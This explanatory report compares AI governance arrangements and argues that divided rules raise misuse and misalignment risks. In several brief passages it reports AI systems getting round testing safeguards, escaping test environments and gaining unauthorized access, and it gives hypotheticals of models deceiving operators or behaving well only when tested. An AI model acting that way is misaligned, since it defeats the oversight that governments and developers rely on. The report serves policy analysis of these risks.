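# International AI institutes and shared evaluation protocols: how they differ from a world government, and why divided rules are considered dangerous

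## Basic terms, and what would count as a world government

International coordination on AI risk is the work governments do together to learn what the most advanced AI systems can do, agree on how to test them, and respond when something goes wrong. Government institutes test the same models and compare results. Scientists from many countries write joint reports, and officials pass on warnings about incidents. Some leaders also want a new international agency that could check whether companies and states keep their promises.

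This work is international because companies in a few countries build the most capable models, and people in nearly every country use them. A government can easily end up dealing with the effects of a system that it never approved and cannot inspect.

Some people see such plans as the beginnings of a world government. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "world government" means.

### The AI terms

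A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a holiday, unlike a program that only plays chess. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model at its release in March 2023, but it isn't one now.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. An evaluation protocol is the written procedure that sets the tasks, settings, scoring and reporting for such a test.

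An AI institute is a government-mandated body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, can test a model and publish what it finds, but it can't order a company to withdraw the model.

An AI system can do harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, as when a criminal tells it to break into a bank's computers. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intended. For example, an employee might ask it to tidy up some bank records, and it might break into other accounts because this is a quick way to finish the job. The most serious outcome of misalignment is loss of control, where people can no longer correct the system or shut it down.

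Misuse and misalignment can look alike from the outside. In September 2026, a group of national leaders and ministers warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Either could fit that description, and we could tell which it was only by knowing who had asked the systems to do what.

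### Three kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of AI governance among separate authorities and methods. The term covers three problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Differing rules are the most familiar form of division. For example, one country might require developers to let outsiders test a model before release, while its neighbour has no such requirement. A company could then lawfully release an untested model in the second country but not in the first.

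Rival institutions can cause trouble even where national laws agree. For example, two international bodies might each collect reports of AI incidents, with different members and different forms. Companies would have to report twice, and a warning sent to one body may never reach the other. A government that dislikes one body's demands could also work with the other instead.

Different testing rules can also produce results that nobody can compare. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving a certain kind of task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%. If the attempts are independent, an institute that allows ten and counts the task as solved if any of them works will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both institutes have measured the same model correctly, but a minister who reads both reports will probably conclude that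 one of them is wrong.

An evaluation protocol can fix this last problem. An international network of AI institutes finished its first guidance on good testing practice in 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria testers use to score them. But comparable scores don't produce common rules, because two governments could agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to allow it. Governments with identical laws could also get incompatible results if their institutes ran the tests differently.

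### What makes an authority a world government

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the idea as "all humankind united under one common political authority". This description is too loose to tell which real organisations qualify, because many have nearly every country as a member and authority over some matters.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined a government by its supreme legal and coercive authority over a population and a territory. A world government would hold that authority over the whole planet. It would make law that binds all states, including those that voted against it or never signed anything, and it would have the power to enforce that law on a state that refuses. States would also have no right to leave, because a state that could leave whenever it disliked a law would be bound only for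 as long as it was willing to stay.

An eighteenth-century plan shows what the full set looks like. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a perpetual and irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress to judge their disputes. If a member defied the congress, the others would declare it a public enemy and go to war against it together, at common expense. This was a government over states in every sense that matters here, though only for Europe. Immanuel Kant, writing in 1795, preferred for the conditions of the time a federation that would protect each state's freedom without acquiring any power like that of a state. (Philosophers still disagree about whether a world state would be desirable, or even possible.)

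The European Union is a hard case because its laws bind even members that voted against them, and its court can fine members. But it covers only part of one continent, and Britain left it in 2020. It therefore has much of the first two features within its region but lacks the third.

An authority could also have all three features for only one subject. An agency that made AI law for every state, could impose it by force, and allowed no exit would be a world government only for AI. That is much less than Saint-Pierre had in mind, but a state that cares about its independence might object to it almost as strongly.

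Most international arrangements are of other kinds:

- A treaty is a legally binding agreement, but it binds only the states that choose to join, and many treaties let them leave again.
- An intergovernmental organisation is a standing body, usually with a treaty behind it, in which member states meet, vote and employ a staff. Its powers are the ones its members gave it.
- A non-binding declaration is a public statement of what governments intend or want. The September 2026 call is an example. Twenty-two leaders and ministers put their names to it, and none of them took on a legal duty by doing so.
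- A technical network links expert bodies so that they can compare methods and results. The network of AI institutes belongs here: its members publish advice on how to test, and a member that ignores the advice has broken no law.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Names are a poor guide to where a body stands. An "agency" may have no powers, and a "network" may have a lot of influence. Five questions do better:

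1. What do the members share?
2. Who decides, and can some members outvote others?
3. Does a decision bind a member that disagrees with it?
4. What follows if a member breaks the rules?
5. Can a member leave, and what would it lose?

The questions about binding force, breach and exit are direct tests for the features of a world government. The other two are included because members can greatly change each other's behaviour just by sharing information or agreeing on a method.

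### Trying the questions on civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, has 193 member countries. It is based on the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention. Under Article 1, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, which is far from world government.

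The members mainly share technical standards. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigations. A new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption, longer than some frontier AI models remain among the most capable. The treaty covers only civil aircraft, not military, customs or police planes.

Each state has one vote in an Assembly, which elects a smaller Council, and the Council adopts the standards. The Council recently grew from 36 seats to 40, and the Assembly filled the new seats on 20 November 2026 (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*, 2026). Thome's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026) lists all 40 members, which include the United States and China but not Russia. Adopting a new annex of standards takes two-thirds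 of the Council, now 27 votes. The annex then normally takes effect within three months for all 193 member states, unless a majority of them, at least 97, object.

Article 38 makes this much weaker than legislation, which it otherwise closely resembles. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different one, can keep its own rule. It has to notify ICAO, and the Council then tells the other states.

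*Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022) says all member states are legally obliged to implement the standards, while ICAO calls interpreting and implementing them a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities. The treaty's text seems to support something in between, since a state must either comply or give notice that it doesn't. The high seas, where no state owns the airspace, are an exception. Under Article 12, the rules in force there are the ones made under the treaty.

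However, a government that opts out of a standard and keeps a laxer rule at home may limit where its airlines can fly. Article 33 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* requires members to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews, but only if the requirements for those certificates meet the international minimum. This is a conditional form of mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts another's test or certificate in place of its own. An aircraft whose certificate records that it fell short of a standard can fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters.

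ICAO also does verification, meaning that it checks whether members do what they promised. Its auditors examine how well governments supervise aviation safety, and do not audit airlines. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 member states. A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO (2025) told its Assembly that the average score was 67.71% at the end of 2024. At that time, nine significant safety concerns remained open in six states, including Russia. When auditors find such a concern, they tell all member states, and each state decides for itself how to respond.

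The auditors depend on the cooperation of the governments they audit. From 2022 to 2024, states asked to postpone about 30% of the audits in a parallel programme on aviation security.

When a state plainly breaks ICAO's rules, the usual consequence is publicity. After Belarus forced an airliner to divert in 2021, Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explained that the agency had no power to close the country's airspace or impose any other sanction. In 2022 the ICAO Council objected that Russia was registering aircraft already registered in another country, which Article 18 forbids. The Council called on Russia to remedy the violations urgently, asked for any that continued to be reported to all members, and referred the matter to the Assembly, according to AIN's *ICAO Calls on Russia to Cease Dual Aircraft Registration* (2022).

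States can go further and bring a formal dispute before the Council, where the penalties are more serious. If an airline defies a final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline. A state in default loses its votes in the Assembly and the Council. A final decision can take many years. In 2025 the Council ruled against Russia over flight MH17, the Malaysian airliner that a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) reported in June that Russia wants to overturn the ruling. By November Russia had a suit at the International Court of Justice, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Under Article 86, an appeal suspends such a ruling until the judges decide.

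Even at the end of that process, ICAO has no force of its own to send. Its heaviest penalty works only because each member state controls its own airspace and can ban a foreign airline from it.

A member can leave on one year's notice under Article 95. It would keep full control of its own airspace, but Article 33 would no longer require other countries to recognize its aircraft and pilots. That would be a large loss for a country with international airlines, and it probably does more to keep states in than any of the penalties.

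## EU, US and Chinese rules for the same models in 2026

No treaty obliges one government to accept another's test of a frontier AI model, the way the Chicago Convention does for aircraft certificates, so a developer that has satisfied one authority has to start again with the next.

Suppose a California company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion has trained a frontier model called Heron and hopes to offer it to the public in the European Union, the United States and China. The company would face different demands in each place.

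### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Heron's developer would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Heron would almost certainly also count as a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, which could do harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the Act's requirement that the developer evaluate the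 model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". So the developer does the routine testing itself and needs no permit to release Heron.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Until 2 August 2026 it could only talk to developers informally, but now it can compel them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how a case might escalate. The office would usually start by demanding documents. If these didn't settle the matter, it could evaluate Heron itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. If it found a breach or a serious systemic risk, it could order the company to fix the problem, restrict Heron's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. The company could also offer commitments, and the Commission could make them legally binding and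 close the case.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Heron's developer could owe up to €300 million. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same ceiling to companies that refuse to hand over information or allow access, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for those refusals. The Commission must hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

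The European Commission's AI Office is small for such strong powers. Before they took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office has so far used the mildest of its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received one, and those with systemic-risk models got extra questions.

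The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The first of these duties will now apply in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The Omnibus didn't delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement began on schedule. Heron's developer therefore already has to assess the model's large-scale risks, while a recruitment firm that builds a hiring tool on Heron has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

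### Do the EU's rules cover a model before its release?

If Heron broke out of its test environment and into a hospital's computers a month before release, it isn't clear that the AI Office could do anything. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of roughly this kind.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. Lawmakers did this to support innovation and protect scientific freedom, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, treats this as a structural gap, because a model can be dangerous in the laboratory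 before anyone sells it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the Act is "product legislation", which makes it hard to apply to something that isn't yet a product.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, pointed out that the exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the model reached the hospital, though the company could reply that nobody chose to run such a test.

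I̶n̶ practice the answer may depend on what the company does with the model afterwards.

If the company later releases Heron, the Commission can say that the duty to assess risks already applied during development. A model that the company never releases is a harder case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in its incident, and argues that the Act may still cover such models.

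The Commission hasn't yet tested its reading. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

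### The United States

In the United States, Heron's developer would deal with a federal government that asks for cooperation and with states that impose some duties.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations such as hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the category.

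If Heron qualified, its developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The arrangement is voluntary, so the developer could offer less time or none. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

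It is less clear what officials would do with Heron once they had it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order gives no purpose for the access beyond identifying covered models. The order also gives little role to the main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the American AI institute, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consultative role under the order.

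CAISI made its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. The government's 2025 AI plan extended CAISI's brief beyond hacking to include biological and nuclear risks, according to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*. So Heron might go through two federal tests, one or neither. Tanner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new framework would connect to CAISI's work or run alongside it.

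Heron's developer would not be fined for declining all of this. But the federal government is also a large customer, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The order applies to limits on use, not to refusals to be tested, but a company that depends on federal contracts may be reluctant to do either.

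California and New York go further than the federal government. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, far less than the €300 million the same company could owe in Europe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

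Two US states can therefore set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, though New York and California coordinated their definitions of an incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

State law may also cover some of the laboratory work in dispute in Europe. Huxiu notes that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model when deciding whether the law covers it, and that an Illinois law includes development as a trigger. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Before that, the states rely on risk assessments of internal use and on yearly outside audits.

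### China

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can ask the company to explain its training data and methods, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures exempt companies that research or develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

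Heron would thus face a compulsory official check in China that it wouldn't face in Europe or America. But part of this check is political. According to Just Security, China vets models for agreement with "core socialist values" and makes them refuse questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. A model that passes this part of the check could still be very good at breaking into banks.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This sounds close to the European Commission's position, but the plan doesn't yet bind any developer.

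In October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not one that gives foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. These controls would matter less to Heron than to a Chinese competitor that wanted to run its best model in a foreign data centre.

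### Two rival groupings

China and the United States have each brought other countries into their own projects, but neither project sets common rules for its members on frontier models.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to work together on innovation, and especially for poorer countries to build their own AI industries. According to Tanner and colleagues, some experts at a closed discussion that month called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. These experts also thought that Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing open models than the government had through diplomacy.

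Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is about supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. Its members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten members, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department has also offered to fund practical projects through three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. One project would speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Several experts questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

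WAICO's signatories included no Western countries, so the United States, the EU and Germany belong only to Pax Silica. Any overlap would have to come from Pax Silica's other members. A country such as Kazakhstan could in principle join both, because a non-binding declaration can't prevent it from signing another agreement.

The groupings are therefore a poor guide to the rules a developer will face. The EU and the United States are both in Pax Silica, yet the EU could impose a large fine on Heron's developer for withholding information that it need not give the US federal government.

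### The hold on Claude Fable 5

Pax Silica's members also want to know whether they can count on getting American models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government put a hold on its release. By 1 July Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the briefing by Tanner and colleagues, had described an "embargo on Anthropic's latest models" and argued that it had badly damaged the government's hopes of exporting American AI.

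The hold is hard to reconcile with the executive order signed a week before the launch. The order's framework is voluntary and creates no power to license models, so the government must have relied on some other authority or on the company's cooperation.

The hold worried America's partners. At the discussion on 23 July, participants said that many Pax Silica signatories were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to US frontier models. The remarks are anonymous and include no count, so it's hard to say how far trust fell. But the worry is reasonable, because a country that relies on an American model can lose access through a decision in Washington on which it has no vote. Some participants also said that companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive.

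### Where the rules agree and conflict

Most differences between the three systems are not strict conflicts. Heron's developer could write the EU's documents, meet California's deadlines and pass China's assessment, although this would take time and money. The differences could still be dangerous.

In a strict conflict, obeying one government means disobeying or displeasing another. Political content is the clearest example. China requires certain refusals, while the US government wants to use its purchasing power against "ideological bias" in models. To sell in both markets, a company would probably need two versions of Heron. Secrecy could cause another conflict if American officials shared a classified assessment of Heron with its developer. The company might be unable to pass it to the AI Office, which can fine companies for incomplete answers.

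| Subject | EU | United States | China | Agree or conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by the developer | Documents for the AI Office; public summary of training content | Voluntary at federal level; public safety reports in California | Algorithm filing; explanations on request | Agree that some disclosure is needed, except at US federal level |
| Official check before release | None required | Voluntary | Compulsory for services that could influence public opinion | Differ |
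| Main concern of official checks | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | Hacking under the executive order; wider risks at CAISI | Security and political content | Overlap on security |
| Models still in the laboratory | Disputed | Some state duties reach internal use | Exempt if not offered to the public | Differ |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | None in the executive order | Yes, by suspending the service | EU and China agree |
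| Heaviest penalty described here | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York | Suspension of the service | Differ greatly |
| Political content | No required viewpoint | Federal buyers oppose "ideological bias" | Must fit "core socialist values" | Conflict |

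## Why divided rules are thought to raise misuse and misalignment risks

A dangerous AI system can do harm far beyond the country that allowed it. People often give this as the reason for common rules, but it isn't enough on its own, because common rules could also be bad. To show that divided rules are dangerous, we also need to explain how the differences themselves make harm more likely.

Divided rules could raise misuse and misalignment risks in at least five ways. Companies may move to the country with the laxest rules. Competition may push them to cut safety work. The least careful actor's choices may determine the risk for everyone. Warnings may not reach other countries, and models that anyone can download spread across borders. Accepting one of these arguments doesn't require accepting the others.

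### Moving to the laxest country

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the least demanding rules. Suppose California made Heron's developer wait for six months of outside tests before training a bigger model, while a small country with cheap electricity required nothing. The company could train the new model there and sell it everywhere. The skipped tests might have found a misuse risk, such as safeguards that criminals could easily get round, or a sign of misalignment, such as the model deceiving its operators.

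The argument holds only if strict rules are costly, the company can move, and moving puts it beyond the reach of the rules. The last condition often fails. Heron's developer would have to give up its European customers to escape the EU's AI Act, wherever it trained the model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) discusses how a company could instead try to avoid the rules by having a person sign off on each of the system's decisions and then arguing that Europeans receive human decisions. A law that depends on sales also does little to control a model that never leaves the laboratory.

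Arbitrage can continue even under a shared law if national authorities apply it differently. The AI Act provides for "sandboxes", in which a regulator lets a company try out a system under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies may choose whichever country's sandbox seems least strict.

It is also doubtful that frontier AI developers could easily move to escape strict rules. Sellers of digital tokens had reason to fear US enforcement after July 2017. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains that they might have moved their sales to Europe because buyers anywhere could take part, so relocating probably cost little. A frontier developer needs very large data centres and scarce specialists, which are much harder to move.

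More direct evidence on relocation comes from start-ups. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 interviews with founders and executives who had moved all or part of a company out of the EU. Most had left mainly for bigger markets and better funding. Many also wanted more flexible regulation, but all of the companies kept their technical and research work in the EU. The study covered only companies that had left, so it can't show how many would have stayed under other rules. Still, the fact that research stayed in the EU is some evidence against the arbitrage argument, because a dangerous new model would come from research work.

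Frontier developers delay some products in the EU and UK. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the models reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. The study tentatively attributed 56 of 68 such cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, although the AI Office couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on these models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' caution that enforcement might create barriers later.

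It is hard to tell from public sources why companies slow their launches, since a company may have its own reasons for blaming a regulator. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers believe companies do it to make a political point.

Delaying a launch in a strict country is close to the opposite of regulatory arbitrage. Customers there wait longer, but they may benefit from the delay if the model turns out to be dangerous.

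### Do governments race to the bottom?

Companies can also weaken a country's rules without leaving, if its government believes they might. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and criticises the belief that countries must give up protective rules to keep pace.

Governments have some reason to worry that regulation will hold back their technology companies. The EU's data protection law cut the number of venture capital deals that American investors made in the EU by 13%, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), though the decline later eased. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with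 requirements, while 60% had not. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* attributes Europe's lag in AI more to finance, energy costs, talent and computing power than to the AI Act, which was not yet fully in force.

Corporate tax is a better case for the pessimists. The average headline rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 23% two decades later, although revenue held up much better. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. Environmental rules have sometimes become stricter instead. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers and other states followed. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". It works when a strict jurisdiction has a market too large for companies to abandon, as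 the EU does.

There is slight evidence of downward pressure in AI policy. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the places with more developed AI industries tended to choose voluntary rules, while the most demanding duties were in drafts that no legislature had passed. South Korea, which has a framework law, differed from Japan, Singapore and India. The mapping doesn't show why this pattern exists. Governments with an AI industry may fear losing it, or they may listen to it more. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, discusses regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself rather than the public. Capture could happen even if no company were able to relocate.

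I suspect that's too strong a conclusion to draw from twenty jurisdictions, but the tax record makes it hard to dismiss.

### Cutting safety work to win a race

Two companies that both want to be careful may still act carelessly because each fears that the other will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

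A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins have now become riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

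*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With *µ* = 1.5 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the risk is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 40% for five.

More information about capabilities raises the risk. With two teams at maximum enmity, the risk rises from 25% to 50% if each team learns its own capability, and to about 52% if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When both capabilities are known, a leader with a rival close behind has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead.

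Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, though it is still safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

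This model has no governments, but we can add one by treating a law as a minimum value of *s*. If every team has the same minimum, nobody can win by going below it. If the law binds only some teams, the others can still gain an advantage by going below the minimum, and only the winner's safety matters. But an unregulated team may not need to lower *s* as much as before, because its regulated rival is easier to beat. So the model gives a reason to prefer a common strict rule to a partial one, but it doesn't show that a partial rule is worse than none.

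The easiest assumption to dispute is that safety work always slows a team down. A company may lose customers if its model is unreliable, and some safety work makes a model more useful. It is also doubtful that the first team wins everything when several companies release similar models within months of each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead models an ordinary market in which firms build products on a provider's AI model. It still finds a collective-action problem, in which each firm's own choice differs from what would be best for the industry. A required minimum can raise the provider's safety investment, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market.

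The race mainly raises the risk of misalignment, since a team that skips precautions may build a system it can't control. It can also leave weak safeguards against misuse. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the concern that competition between the United States and China could lead governments and industry to cut corners in this way.

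The result on information suggests that governments could add to the danger by testing models together, because their tests reveal who is ahead. The added danger is probably small, since companies already publish many of their scores. Governments can share methods of making models safe without revealing how close a rival is.

### The least careful actor decides for everyone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. One person's misjudgment was enough to give the whole country a lasting pest.

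*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several actors all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take a step that affects them all. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error. The actor with the highest estimate decides whether it happens, and the highest of many estimates will usually be too high.

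For example, five governments might each be able to allow the release of a certain model. If the true value of the release is −1, it does more harm than good. If each government's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, a single government will wrongly judge the release to be good about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five will do so is about 58%.

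Leaving the matter to national law only recreates the problem between nations, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because the nation with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. They suggest that actors pool their information, demand stronger evidence when many others could also act, or defer to a majority vote. If the five governments in the example voted and kept to the result, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 3%.

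A vote against a release helps only if the governments that wanted the release comply. Bostrom and colleagues propose an unenforced moral norm of deferring to the group. A government that expects large profits from a release may well ignore such a norm, and forcing it to comply would take a much stronger institution.

Vetoes have the opposite fault. If the release had a value of +1 and each of the five governments could block it, at least one would wrongly do so about 58% of the time. A central body that needed unanimity would therefore block many good proposals, including useful safety rules. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions in this way.

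*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that unilateral action has often been good for the world. It mentions Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, among others, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not support their principle, though they suspect we remember the successes better than the failures. The objection seems weaker for AI companies, which have a strong commercial reason to act and often a lot of money behind them.

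The model also assumes the errors are independent, but governments that read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always made the same errors, the chance of a wrong release would be 16%, and a vote wouldn't lower it.

This mechanism can lead to misuse if a developer releases a model that helps people make weapons, or to misalignment if a developer trains a system that nobody knows how to control.

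### Warnings that stop at a border

Suppose testers in Japan discover that a model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. They inform their own government. The next week, a hospital in Brazil gives the same model access to its patient records, because nobody there has heard about the problem.

Divided rules make this more likely if they leave countries disagreeing about what to report and with no agreed place to report it. The warning also has to come early enough, and the people who receive it have to be willing to act.

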